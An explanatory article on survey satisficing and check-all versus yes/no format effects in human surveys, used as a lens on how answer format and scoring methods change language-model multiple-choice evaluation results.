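# Survey satisficing and mode effects as a model for how answer format changes AI evaluation results

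## How people answer survey questions, and how models are given test questions

In survey research, satisficing means giving an acceptable answer with less effort than the best answer would need. Researchers have long known that one person can answer the same question differently when only its form changes, for instance from a list of boxes to a series of yes/no questions, and they use satisficing to explain this. People often test language models (programs that produce text by predicting it a small piece at a time) with multiple-choice questions, and a model's score can also change with the way it has to give its answer. Whether satisficing explains this too depends on how exactly it explains people's answers, and on what happens between a test question and a model's score.

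The format of a survey question can change how people answer it. In *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006) asked students at Washington State University which of 12 descriptions fitted their campus. One random group got a single list and marked every description that applied (select-all), while another had to answer yes or no to each description (forced choice). The select-all group marked 4.4 descriptions on average, and the forced-choice group said yes to 6.6.

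A student given the list can mark the first few descriptions that seem right and move on, and nothing on the screen will show that the student didn't read the rest. The yes/no version requires an answer to each of the 12 questions, and thinking about a description for a moment tends to bring up reasons why it applies. Smyth and colleagues point out that an empty box on a list can mean that the description does not apply, that the student is undecided, or that the student overlooked it. An analyst who counts every blank as a "no" treats these three cases as the same.

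The true number may not be 6.6. Some people tend to say yes or agree whatever the content, a habit called acquiescence, which could make the yes/no count too high, just as skimming could make the list count too low.

### The four steps of answering

Psychologists usually divide answering a survey question into four steps: comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski's book *The Psychology of Survey Response* breaks each step down further, and Effortmark's *Book review* of it lists the parts. Suppose one of the campus descriptions is "friendly". In comprehension, the student works out what information is wanted and links the key terms to concepts (friendly to whom, and does "campus" include the town?). In retrieval, the student chooses a way to search memory, recalls specific or general memories, and fills in missing details. In judgment, the student assesses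 whether those memories are complete and relevant, and combines them into a view. In response, the student fits that view to the available answers and sometimes edits it before giving it.

Switching from a list to yes/no questions changes the response step, since the student now clicks "yes" or "no" instead of ticking or not ticking. It can also change how much retrieval and judgment the student does before responding. A full answer to the list requires both steps for each of the 12 descriptions, but the student can submit the list without doing them all.

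Optimizing means carrying out every step of answering a question with full care. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, lists motives that might lead someone to optimize, including self-expression, intellectual challenge, altruism and a wish to help governments make better decisions. But he thinks it is unrealistic to expect everyone to do so throughout a questionnaire. Some people agree to take part more or less automatically, and others use up their goodwill after a few questions.

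Satisficing can be weak or strong. In weak satisficing, the person still goes through all four steps but does so carelessly, reading the question less closely, searching memory briefly and settling on an answer without much thought. In strong satisficing, the person skips retrieval and judgment altogether and picks an answer that looks reasonable from the wording, or picks at random. Krosnick treats optimizing and strong satisficing as the ends of a continuum. A student who considers the top four campus descriptions carefully and glances at the other eight is somewhere in the middle.

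*The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (Tourangeau, 2018) describes satisficing as a useful supplement to the four-step model, because that model had neglected motivation. The steps show where an answer can go wrong, and satisficing adds a reason why someone who could do them properly might not make the effort.

### Krosnick's theory

The word "satisficing" comes from Herbert Simon, the American economist and psychologist, who used it in the 1950s for the way people settle for a satisfactory solution instead of searching for the best one. Oppenheimer (2009) summarizes the underlying idea as people having limited cognitive resources and trying to minimize effort. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, applied it to survey answers, and Krosnick set out the full theory in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). Satisficing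 becomes more likely as the task gets harder, and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation rise. Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, write it as a formula:

$$p(\text{satisficing}) = \frac{a_1(\text{task difficulty})}{a_2(\text{ability}) \times a_3(\text{motivation})}$$

The $a$ terms are weights. The formula shows the direction of each influence and how they combine, but it can't be used to calculate actual probabilities, because difficulty, ability and motivation have no agreed units and nothing keeps the result below 1. Krosnick thought the effects might simply add up but were more likely to multiply. If they multiply and the weights are all 1, then for a person with ability 2 and motivation 4, doubling the difficulty from 1 to 2 raises the result from 0.125 to 0.25. With motivation at 2, the same change in difficulty raises it from 0.25 to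 0.5, which is twice as large an increase. If the effects only added up, the same change in difficulty would raise the result by the same amount for everyone. A test of the multiplying version therefore has to look at combinations, such as hard questions put to tired people.

In Krosnick's account, difficulty includes how hard it is to interpret the question and to retrieve and handle the relevant memories, how fast an interviewer reads, and whether anything distracts the respondent. Ability includes general skill at complex thinking, practice at thinking about the topic, and having a ready-made opinion. Motivation depends on how much respondents enjoy thinking, how important the topic is to them, whether they believe the survey will be useful, how tired they are, and how the interviewer behaves.

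The theory links satisficing to a set of behaviors, which Roberts and colleagues sort as follows.

| Behavior | Form of satisficing | What the respondent does |
|---|---|---|
| Response order effects | Weak | Picks the first acceptable option, which favors one end of the list |
| Acquiescence | Weak | Agrees with statements regardless of content |
| Endorsing the status quo | Strong | Picks "keep things the same" on questions about policy change |
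| Non-differentiation | Strong | Gives many items the same point on a rating scale |
| Saying "don't know" | Strong | Avoids forming or giving an opinion |
| Mental coin-flipping | Strong | Picks at random |

The theory makes a fairly specific prediction about order effects, the behavior most relevant to lists of options. Someone reading a list starts at the top, finds reasons to favor the early options, and then tires or stops, so weak satisficing should produce primacy, a tendency to choose options near the start. Someone hearing a list has little time to consider each option before the next and remembers the last ones best, so the result should mostly be recency, a tendency to choose options near the end. Earlier findings had seemed inconsistent, but when Krosnick separated the studies of categorical questions (those whose options do not form a scale) into seen and heard lists, every order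 effect in the seen lists was primacy and nearly every one in the heard lists was recency.

The evidence for the three causes is mixed. Krosnick and Alwin used a 1980 American survey in which about a third of 1,468 adults rated how important it is for a child to have each of 13 qualities, such as honesty and good manners. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating. More educated people varied their ratings more (a correlation of 0.25), which fits the prediction about ability. But parents, who presumably care more about the topic, did not vary their ratings more than people without children. Krosnick later reported that order effects were also no stronger among people who thought a question's topic less important. These results give decent support for ability as a cause, but not for the part of motivation that comes from caring about the topic.

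Another problem is that researchers cannot observe satisficing directly. Krosnick and Alwin admitted that they had no clear-cut way to tell whether a given respondent was satisficing, so they used flat ratings as a proxy. But a person who rates all 13 qualities "extremely important" may believe that they are. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 articles on satisficing and note that most of this research uses signs of poor answers as proxies for it. They describe the findings as mixed. Satisficing should produce the behaviors in the table, but each of them can have other causes.

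### Mode effects, format effects and inflated counts

A mode effect is a difference in answers caused by the channel used to ask the question, such as telephone, paper or web. A format effect is a difference caused by how the respondent must give the answer, with the channel held fixed. The campus result is a format effect, because both groups of students answered on the web.

Surveys commonly ask yes/no questions by telephone but use select-all lists on paper and on the web (Smyth, Christian and Dillman, 2008). If the telephone respondents then endorse more options, the cause could be the telephone or the yes/no format. Separating the two effects requires changing one at a time. When Smyth, Christian and Dillman compared yes/no questions across the telephone and the web, the answers were similar, which suggests that the format is the cause.

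Language models usually receive and return text, so turning a select-all item into separate yes/no prompts changes only the format. The closest equivalent to a mode effect would be a difference in a model's answers when it is given the same item once as text and once as speech.

"Inflated" needs similar care. A count of selected options is too high only against some standard, and there are three in use:

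- the truth, when the question has an answer key or the researcher can check the facts
- the count that another format produces
- the number the question asked for, as in "choose two"

The instruction and the answer key can disagree about a single answer. Suppose four options are correct, the instruction is to choose two, and the respondent chooses three. That is one more than the instruction allows and one fewer than the key lists. In the campus survey, 6.6 is high compared with 4.4, but there is no answer key for whether a campus is friendly, so the comparison alone cannot show whether yes/no questions inflate the count or lists deflate it. Test questions for models normally have a key, so researchers can directly measure over-selection (marking more options than are correct) and under-selection (marking fewer).

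### How a model gets a question, and how researchers read its answer

A language model receives a question as one stretch of text, without a screen or boxes. The software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model produces a probability for every possible next token. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,604 select-all questions, gives smaller models a plain prompt containing a paragraph, a question, the lettered options, an instruction to select all the correct ones, and the word "Answers:". Its yes/no version shows a single option as a statement and asks for only "Yes" or "No".

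That yes/no version differs from the survey kind because the model gets each statement in a separate prompt, with nothing about the others, and so judges each one independently. A student who answers 12 yes/no questions in one sitting can remember, or even see, the earlier answers. The model's yes/no version also takes more computation than the list form. Xu and colleagues needed 15,517 runs of the model to cover in yes/no form what took 1,650 runs in list form.

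There are two main ways to get from the model's output to an answer. In first-token scoring, researchers ignore what the model would go on to write and look only at the probabilities for its first output token. For a question with one correct answer, they take the most probable letter:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(a \mid \text{prompt})$$

This is quick and always yields an answer. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) still uses it, limiting the output to a single token and turning the model's scores for A, B, C and D into probabilities that add up to 1. That rescaling can hide how likely the model was to begin with something other than a letter. If a model gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.10 and the word "Sure" 0.60, rescaling over the letters raises A to 0.75. A then looks like a confident choice, although the model would most likely have opened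 with "Sure". *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines the raw and rescaled figures separately for this sort of measurement.

Taking the most probable letter gives only one option, so select-all items need a different rule. Xu and colleagues counted every option whose probability exceeded a threshold, which they chose for each model using 100 held-out questions. The number of options counted therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of threshold. Because the letters' probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, a threshold of 0.3, for example, could never select more than three options, even if five were correct.

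The other way is to let the model write its answer and read the text, which often gives a different answer from the first token. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *My Answer is C*, using six models trained to follow instructions. For Llama2-7b-Chat, a small model from 2023, the two answers differed on 51.4% of the questions in MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Its accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by text. For Mixtral 8x7b, the two answers differed on 9.0% of the questions, and the accuracies were almost equal.

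Some of the reasons are simple. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token, "A", is an English article but also a valid option letter. The wording of the prompt matters too. When Wang and colleagues included a sample question whose answer line was "Answer: C", Llama2-70b-Chat chose C on about 85% of opinion questions under first-token scoring, compared with 32.1% with a different instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly. Someone who saw only the first-token results might have attributed them to a persistent preference for the letter C.

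For most current models, researchers only partly control this choice. Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the first token they write is a poor guide to the final answer. Token probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models. In *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, the researchers could get them for GPT-4o but not for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5, o3-mini or DeepSeek R1.

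Extracting answers from written replies introduces its own errors. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) uses a typical method, which looks for a phrase such as "The answer is (A)", then for the first isolated letter in the last sentence, and marks the reply wrong if it finds neither. A hand check of 200 replies found the extraction correct in 98.5%. That accuracy is good, but the questions each had one answer, and answers are harder to extract from reasoning models' replies. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) applied several extraction rules to the same model outputs and found that the distribution of answers shifted considerably from rule to rule.

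On select-all questions, a bad rule for extracting answers can create over-selection even when the model didn't over-select. Xu and colleagues show GPT-4o's reply to a question about which of six topics fit a news item on a wheat tender. The reply goes through all six, rejects four, and ends with "A. Wheat, C. Grain". A program that collected every option letter in it would record six selections. To avoid this, they required the model to give its chosen letters in JSON, a structured data format. Where that failed (under 3% of cases for the larger models), another model and human labelers extracted the answer. They also combined the answers when a reply contained more than one piece of JSON, so a model that first wrote A, C and D and then corrected itself to A and C would probably be recorded as selecting all three.

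Their prompts also tell the model that more than one option is correct, while the students rating their campus had no such hint about how many descriptions to mark.

### Scoring a set of answers

Once the selected options are known, scoring compares them with the key. Call the selected set $S$ and the correct set $C$, and write $|S|$ for the number of options in $S$. Then:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap C|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{Jaccard index} = \frac{|S \cap C|}{|S \cup C|}$$

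Precision is the share of selected options that are correct, and recall is the share of correct options that the model selected. The Jaccard index divides the number of correct selections by the number of options that are selected, correct or both, so wrong selections and omissions both lower it. Exact match is 1 if the selected and correct sets are identical and 0 otherwise. Count difference, $|S| - |C|$, is the number of selected options minus the number of correct options. Researchers average each measure over all questions in a test.

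Suppose A, C and D are correct and the model chooses A and C. Both choices are correct, so precision is 1. The model found two of the three correct options, so recall is 2/3, and the Jaccard index is also 2/3. Exact match is 0 and count difference is −1. The table shows two other selections for the same question.

| Selected | Precision | Recall | Jaccard index | Exact match | Count difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
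| A, C | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| A, B, C | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | +1 |

Exact match gives all three the same failing score. Count difference separates them, but it doesn't measure which options the model chose. The middle row has the right number of options but the lowest Jaccard index of the three. Averaging can also hide errors, since a model that marks one option too many on half the questions and one too few on the other half has an average count difference of zero. Xu and colleagues therefore also report the average absolute difference, which would be 1 for such a model.

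## Check-all lists and separate yes/no questions in surveys of people

Surveys of people rarely have an answer key, so most research on lists and yes/no questions compares the two formats with each other, not with the correct answers. Researchers split respondents at random, keep the channel and the options the same, and change only the answer format. The first published experiment of this kind used paper questionnaires. In *Do Respondents Really “Mark All That Apply” on Self-Administered Questions?*, Rasinski, Mingay and Bradburn (1994) added three questions to the field test of a long-running study of American students. On all three, students chose more options on average with yes/no questions than with lists: 3.03 versus 2.86, 2.47 versus 1.53, and 1.18 versus 0.96.

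The yes/no count was therefore 6% higher on one question and 61% higher on another. *Note to Reviewer* (Kaplan, 2024), a research plan from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes the three questions. One was about what the students' school offered, one was about their past experiences, and the one with the largest gap was about why they did not expect to do something in the future. Students could answer the first two from memory, but they probably had to work out their reasons for the third on the spot.

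Smyth and colleagues compared the two formats 16 times, 15 times on the web and once on paper. Their question about the campus was one of these comparisons. The questions had 9 to 15 options and covered facts and behavior as well as opinions. Students chose more options in the yes/no format in all 16 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 15. On average, they chose 4.1 of 12.5 options (about 33%) in the list format and 5.0 (about 40%) in the yes/no format.

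In *Merely Incidental*, Thomas and Klein (2006) ran five web experiments with members of a large commercial panel. The table gives the average share of options people chose. The ranges are for groups of five products that Thomas and Klein analyzed separately.

| Topic | People | List | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways of protesting against a company | 923 | 30.8% | 40.0% |
| Foods used in the past year | 1,254 | 85–88% | 88–92% |
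| Purchases at convenience stores | 1,493 | 16–46% | 23–51% |
| Snacks, drinks and medicines consumed on the move (eight countries) | 25,800 | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| Kitchen appliances owned (five countries) | 6,530 | 43.0% | 48.2% |

The gap was smallest for foods, probably because nearly everyone had used nearly all of them, which left the yes/no figures little room to rise. Across all five experiments, the average option got 44.5% in a list and 51.7% in yes/no form. This 7.2-point gap is close to the 7 points in the student surveys. The options ranked in almost the same order of popularity in both formats, with a correlation of 0.98.

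Callegaro, Murakami and colleagues (2015), in *Yes–no answers versus check-all in self-administered modes*, reviewed experiments comparing the two formats. They found that people choose options 1.42 times as often with yes/no questions as with check-all lists, and that the options' order of popularity stays the same. The direction of the effect is well established, but it is less clear which format gives the wrong answers.

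### Two explanations for one gap

Most researchers who have run these experiments favor satisficing as the explanation, which would make the check-all count too low. Callegaro and colleagues propose acquiescence, which would make the yes/no count too high, as an alternative or additional explanation.

A little algebra shows why the gap alone can't settle this. Suppose that an option truly applies to a share $p$ of people. In the list format, the people it applies to fail to mark it with probability $m$. In the yes/no format, the people it doesn't apply to say yes anyway with probability $a$. If there are no other errors, then:

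$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{p + a(1-p)}_{\text{yes/no}} - \underbrace{p(1-m)}_{\text{list}} = mp + a(1-p)$$

The $mp$ term comes from under-marking and the $a(1-p)$ term from acquiescence. If an option applies to half of people, a 7-point gap could mean that 14% of the people it applies to missed it in the list, that 14% of the people it doesn't apply to said yes, or a mix of the two.

Under-marking matters most for common things (high $p$), because many people could miss them, and acquiescence matters most for rare things (low $p$). This is only a rough guide, since real values of $m$ and $a$ will differ from option to option, but it suggests that very rare and very common options are more informative than those in the middle.

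### Answering time

If people skim check-all lists, they should answer them faster than separate yes/no questions. Smyth and colleagues recorded how long students spent on each web question. The yes/no version always took at least 45% longer than the check-all version, and on average took about two and a half times as long.

Some of the extra time is spent clicking, because respondents click once for every option in the yes/no format but only for the options that apply in a list. Clicking could explain nearly all of the extra time in Thomas and Klein's data. The yes/no format took 4.0 seconds longer for five products and 11.6 seconds longer for 14 appliances, or about 1.7 and 1.5 seconds per extra click. Moving a mouse and clicking could plausibly take that long.

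The student surveys are harder to explain this way. On a question about which food vendors students used, the extra time was also about 1.6 seconds per extra click. But on a question about 14 possible adjustments to the university's budget, it was about 3.8 seconds per extra click. Students given the list had the same 14 adjustments to read, but they spent 14.4 seconds on the whole question, compared with 54.5 seconds for the yes/no group. Many of them probably didn't read and weigh all 14 proposals, which would be difficult in that time.

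People may spend longer on yes/no questions without thinking more about the options. In *The Impact of Question Format on Reading Behaviors*, Fox (2019) tracked people's eyes while they answered both kinds of question. Her preliminary finding was that people may look at the answer boxes for longer in the yes/no format, which could explain some of the extra time. She got usable recordings from only 15 of 40 participants, so the finding is a reason for caution rather than an established result.

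Smyth and colleagues also compared fast and slow respondents within each format. In the list format, students who took longer than average marked 5.6 options on average, and the rest marked 3.7. In the yes/no format, the figures were 5.2 and 5.0. Smyth and colleagues conclude that slow list respondents and nearly all yes/no respondents thought about the options enough, but that fast list respondents, about two thirds of those who got a list, may not have.

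That reading is plausible, but a simpler one is that ticking more boxes takes longer. List questions took between 5 and 19 seconds on average, so two more ticks could move a student from the fast group to the slow one. In the yes/no format everyone clicks the same number of times, so the number of yeses would have no such effect on the time. This difference between the formats would produce the same pattern even if every student had read the whole list.

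### The order of the options

Order effects give a better test, since having more boxes to tick doesn't explain why people would favor the top of the list. Smyth and colleagues showed some lists in both original and reversed order. On eight of ten questions, students who took no longer than average marked options significantly more often when they appeared in the first three positions than in the last three. Slower students did this on only one. Weak satisficing predicts this primacy effect, which appeared mainly among the people most likely to be satisficing.

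Other experiments show this less clearly. Rasinski and colleagues expected more primacy with check-all lists than with yes/no questions but did not find it. Thomas and Klein randomized the order of the options for each person. For foods, people chose later options less often, and in the shorter version this effect seemed somewhat stronger for lists. For convenience-store purchases, position made no difference, even with 20 products.

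In the largest experiment, with 25,800 people, position hardly affected answers in the list format, where 50.5% checked the first product shown and 51.4% checked the fifth. In the yes/no format, the share saying yes rose from 55.6% for the first product to 61.0% for the fifth. The gap between the formats therefore nearly doubled. Skimming the list can't explain this, because the gap grew through the rise in yes answers. People may have fallen into a habit of saying yes, or the earlier products may have helped them remember.

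Thomas and Klein found better support for satisficing when they varied the number of products. People given a check-all list of five products marked 2.28 of them on average. When the list also contained 5, 10 or 15 other products, people marked only 2.04 of the same five. In the yes/no format, the average fell from 2.55 to 2.46, but this difference was not significant. This fits the idea that people put limited effort into a list, so each option gets less attention as the list grows.

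Thomas and Klein suggest that people may also glance over a list and mark whatever stands out instead of reading from the top, which would lower the number of items they mark without producing primacy. They may well be right, but this makes the theory harder to test, because a lack of primacy is then only weak evidence against satisficing, even though primacy still counts as evidence for it.

A list also usually lets people finish quickly by choosing "none of these". In the 25,800-person experiment, 17.2% of people with a list chose that option, while 10.4% of the yes/no group said no to all five products. Without those people, the average shares are about 61% for the list and 65% for the yes/no questions, so nearly half of the 8-point gap comes from the larger share of people with a list who reported nothing. Some of them may have clicked "none of these" without reading the list, which would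 be strong satisficing. The option can't explain the whole gap, though, because the gap was just as large for convenience-store purchases, where almost nobody chose "none of these".

### How much do people say yes regardless?

Smyth and colleagues tested for acquiescence by adding a third answer, "don't know" or "neutral", to two of the yes/no questions. They reasoned that if undecided students were saying yes to avoid seeming disagreeable, the third answer would draw people away from "yes". That didn't happen on either question, and on the question about which university sports students followed, "neutral" drew mostly from "no".

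This is decent evidence that undecided students weren't saying yes out of politeness. It is weaker evidence about people who say yes out of habit or carelessness, because they aren't looking for a neutral answer, so offering one might not change how they respond.

Rare options allow a stricter check on how many people say yes to everything. In Thomas and Klein's experiment on appliances, 1.7% of the British yes/no group said they owned a raclette maker (a tabletop grill for melting cheese), compared with 1.4% of the list group. Even if all of those yeses were false, no more than about 1.7% of people could have been saying yes to everything. The gap between the two formats averaged 4.8 points across all 14 appliances in Britain, so indiscriminate yes-saying is too rare in these data to explain most of it.

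The British gaps were largest for less clear-cut items. For example, 25.8% of respondents reported a "multi-cooker" in the yes/no format, compared with 13.8% in the list. Someone unsure whether their slow cooker counts has to decide when asked yes or no, but can leave the box empty in a list. The higher figure could come from better recall, a more generous reading of "multi-cooker", or a tendency to say yes when in doubt, and we can't tell which from these data.

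There is good evidence that some people lean toward yes when they are unsure. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) gave people true/false statements about news from American election campaigns. For each claim, they randomly assigned people to see either the claim (the Pope endorsed Donald Trump) or its negation (the Pope did not endorse him). Without acquiescence, the share who appear to believe the claim should be the same with either wording. Instead, it was higher when believing the claim meant answering "true" rather than "false", by about 12 points on a low-quality online panel and about 5 points on a better one.

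If the 5 points came from 5% of people who answer "true" to everything, then $a$ would be 0.05, and a yes/no question about something that applies to 30% of people would give a figure 3.5 points too high, about half of the usual gap between formats. But the statements were about events that many people only vaguely remembered. On the better panel, the wording made no significant difference for a widely publicized rumor about immigrants eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. People should be even more certain about whether they own a toaster, so acquiescence probably matters less for questions about their own lives. Surveys that recruit many careless respondents may be an exception.

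### Pew's experiment and its assumption

In 2018, Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, tried to find out which format is more accurate by asking 4,581 American adults about things that people would rather not report. *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019) describes the experiment, which covered 12 unpleasant events, six that might have happened to the respondents themselves and six that might have happened to them or their family. Half of the respondents got two check-all lists, and the other half answered a separate yes/no question about each event.

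The yes/no figure was higher for all 12 events, by 8 points on average. For example, 63% said in the yes/no format that they or a family member had lost a job and struggled to find another, compared with 51% in the list format. Lau and Kennedy argue that the higher figures are closer to the truth, because people are more likely to hide an embarrassing event, such as treatment for addiction, than to invent one. They also replaced the bare "yes" with "Yes, has happened to me", because specific wording like this reduces acquiescence.

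The argument is reasonable for addiction, but the gap there was only 4 points (32% with yes/no questions against 28% with the list). The largest gap, 52% against 36%, was for being overcharged by a mechanic or home repairman, which carries little shame and is partly a matter of opinion. People who hesitated over it in the list may have settled on yes when they had to answer. Bankruptcy fits the argument better, with 37% against 27%. The experiment makes it likely that lists miss some real events, but it doesn't show that such events account for the whole 8-point gap.

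The list respondents reported fewer events than the yes/no respondents, but they didn't favor the first option on the screen noticeably more. For the family events, the first option got 6.6 points more than the last in the list format and 6.4 points more in the yes/no format. For the personal events, the differences were 2.6 and 2.2 points.

An earlier Pew experiment, in 2017, asked 4,867 adults which personal traits described them well. In the yes/no format, 78% said that "honor and duty are my core values" described them, but only 44% marked it in the list format. Pew's assumption doesn't apply to this item because the trait is flattering, so people have more reason to claim it falsely than to hide it. There is also no outside record that could show whether honor and duty are someone's core values.

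Satisficing probably explains part of the difference. In the list version of the trait question, 57% of people marked whichever trait came first and 42% marked whichever came last, while the yes/no version showed no primacy effect. But moving a trait from the worst position to the best added only about 15 points, and the gap between the two versions on honor and duty was 34 points. Some people may also have taken the list as a request for the traits that described them best. If so, they could have thought carefully and left honor and duty unmarked, but still honestly said yes when asked about it alone.

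Other results also suggest that the gap is larger when people form a view than when they recall a fact. *Endorsement of Select All versus Forced Choice Response Options* (Kaplan, Yu and Williams, 2025) compared the formats on four questions with 1,008 people. The gap was 15.0 points for attitudes to surveys, 10.6 for ways of looking for work, 7.7 for appliances that came with the home and 3.2 for mobile apps. Both explanations predict this to some extent. Attitudes take more effort to work out, so people have more to gain by skimming. People are also less sure of their attitudes, which makes it easier to agree.

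### Options together or one at a time

Yes/no questions can appear together in a grid on one screen or separately. Lewis and Sauro (2021) suggested in *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* that this layout choice matters. They asked people which well-known shopping websites they had visited from a set of six and a set of four. Each person answered one set as a check-all list and the other in yes/no form.

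With a yes/no grid, Lewis and Sauro found no difference between the formats, as the 201 respondents chose 54.1% of the sites in both. In a second survey, 260 people answered the yes/no questions as a series, and the figures were 58.5% for yes/no and 55.4% for the list, which was not a statistically significant difference. Lewis and Sauro noted that the only earlier studies with gaps above 2 points were ones known to have asked yes/no questions as a series. Perhaps a grid lets people skim almost as easily as a list does, while a series makes them stop at each option.

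The idea is sensible, but the comparison with earlier studies rests on an arithmetic mistake. Lewis and Sauro divided the average number of options chosen per question by the total number of options across all questions. For example, they put the gap between lists and yes/no grids in a web study by Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008) at 0.9 percentage points. The original figures are 38.3% and 42.3%, a gap of 4 points. The same mistake reduces the gap in the 2006 student surveys from about 7 points to less than 1.

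Thomas and Klein's experiments, which Lewis and Sauro did not include, are more direct evidence that a grid doesn't generally remove the effect. All five used yes/no grids on a single screen, and all five found a gap.

The null result may have more to do with the questions, because a list of four or six famous websites takes little effort to read and gives people little reason to skim. The survey was also small. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.5 points in one direction to 4.4 in the other, which rules out the 7-point average in Thomas and Klein's work but not the 4 points in the 2008 study. The results of the two surveys also don't differ reliably from each other. Showing options one at a time may still raise the count more than a grid does, but a proper test would need to give the same options in both layouts to random groups from the same sample.

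Most respondents in both of Lewis and Sauro's surveys preferred the list, by 72% to 13% over the grid in the first and by 62% to 17% over the series in the second. Lewis and Sauro recommend lists for most research on how people use products, partly because annoyed respondents may drop out. Pew drew the opposite conclusion from its own experiments and now uses yes/no questions in its online surveys whenever possible.

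### Questions with known answers

The most direct way to settle the dispute is to ask about something where the truth is known. Callegaro and colleagues found only a few studies that had tried this by 2015, and those were inconclusive. In 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked Americans which of 12 drinks, including water, they had ever tried. When asked in separate yes/no questions, 99% said they had tried water, compared with 93% who marked it in a list. Among adults under 30, 4% did not report ever having had water in the yes/no format, compared with 16% in the list.

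Everyone in the survey has drunk water, so the list's figure for this item was definitely too low. Carelessness is the likely reason, since drinking water is neither embarrassing nor hard to remember. But the test can detect only underreporting. When the true answer is yes for everybody, acquiescence, or saying yes regardless of the question, can't raise the figure above the truth.

Another YouGov experiment, which covered a dozen experiences and identities, had more room for error in both directions. The median gap between the formats was 4 points. In the yes/no format, 90% of people said they had owned a smartphone, compared with 75% in the list format, and YouGov reports that outside data on phone ownership were closer to the higher figure. The list was unusual, however, because YouGov asked whether respondents knew anyone who had owned one and offered "me", "a family member", "a friend"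 and "an acquaintance" as options. Some people may therefore have ticked a relative but not themselves.

The same experiment also asked about a rare trait, being vegetarian. In the yes/no format, 6% of people said they were vegetarian, compared with 5% in the list format. If 5% of people said yes to everything, the yes/no figure should have been nearly 5 points above the true one. Under-marking predicts a gap of less than a point, because there are few vegetarians to miss. Under-marking therefore fits both the small gap for vegetarians and the 6-point gap for water.

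A stricter test of acquiescence would use an option for which every yes is false. Kaplan, Yu and Williams included such an option, a made-up app called Ksmt, among the ten apps in their survey. But they draw no conclusion from it about which format is more accurate, and they list not knowing the true values as a limitation of their study.

Kaplan's 2024 plan for a larger survey of 3,000 people includes a test that doesn't need known answers. Half of the respondents say which statements reflect how they feel about surveys, and half say which statements do not. For each statement, the two shares should add up to about 100%. Acquiescence would push the total above 100% in the yes/no format, because some people would say yes to either version. Under-marking would pull the total below 100% in the list format, but so would undecided people who would leave the box empty in either version.

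## How the interview channel and screen design change the number of options chosen

Surveys that switch between telephone and web often change the answer format too, because few people could remember a long check-all list read aloud. But the channel can also affect how many options people choose even when the format stays the same.

### What changes with the channel

The table compares four common ways of asking about a set of options. A show card is a printed list that an interviewer hands to the respondent.

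| Version | Who sets the pace | Options | Interviewer | Effort of reporting an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face, show card | Mostly the interviewer | Seen | In the room | Naming it aloud |
| Telephone, yes/no | The interviewer | Heard | On the line | Same as for saying no |
| Web, yes/no | The respondent | Seen | None | One click, same as for "no" |
| Web, list | The respondent | Seen | None | One click, while leaving it blank takes none |

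On a web list, people who want to save effort can be expected to mark too few options, since each one they mark takes an extra click. An interviewer's effect on the count is harder to predict. Interviewers can explain a question and encourage people to take it seriously, which should reduce satisficing. But some people find it awkward to say no to another person, or want to make a good impression.

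d’Ardenne, Collins and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the risk of mode effects*, turned considerations like these into a checklist. They applied it to 1,486 questions from Understanding Society, a British household survey that was moving partly from interviews to the web. They flagged 377 questions for having five or more options, because web respondents may not read them all, especially if they have to scroll. Another risk was "hidden codes", which are answers that an interviewer can record but doesn't read out. If the web version displays such an answer, more people may choose it. These are predictions, and some were hard to make consistently. Pairs of researchers agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a question would tempt people to give a flattering answer.

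Researchers usually predict that people will favor the first options on a list they read (primacy) and the last options on a list they hear (recency). On select-all questions, both effects should also lower the number of options chosen. Suppose that every second option on a list of 12 applies to someone, so the correct count is six. A reader who stops after the eighth option marks four, and a listener who remembers only the last four options reports two.

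The evidence for this prediction is uneven. Jäckle, Campanelli and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Visual and Aural Communication of Categorical Response Options*, describe these order effects as "far from universal". In one of their experiments, face-to-face interviewers gave some people a show card and read the same options aloud to others. Across four experiments, they found support for the idea that seeing the options helps people understand a question and makes them less likely to satisfice. The effects were stronger for more able and more motivated people. A list on a screen may therefore be better than the same list read aloud, even if it is easy to skim.

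### Students by telephone and on the web

In their 2008 experiment, Smyth and colleagues randomly assigned students at Washington State University to a telephone or web survey. The response rate was 59% in both, with 945 students answering by telephone and 1,054 on the web. Four questions appeared in three versions, and the table shows the average share of options students chose.

| Question (number of options) | Web list | Web yes/no | Telephone yes/no |
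|---|---|---|---|
| Services purchased (9) | 27.1% | 28.6% | 29.6% |
| Use of resources (9) | 55.2% | 57.7% | 55.7% |
| University sports followed (15) | 20.7% | 31.4% | 33.4% |
| Possessions (13) | 50.2% | 51.4% | 50.1% |
| Average | 38.3% | 42.3% | 42.2% |

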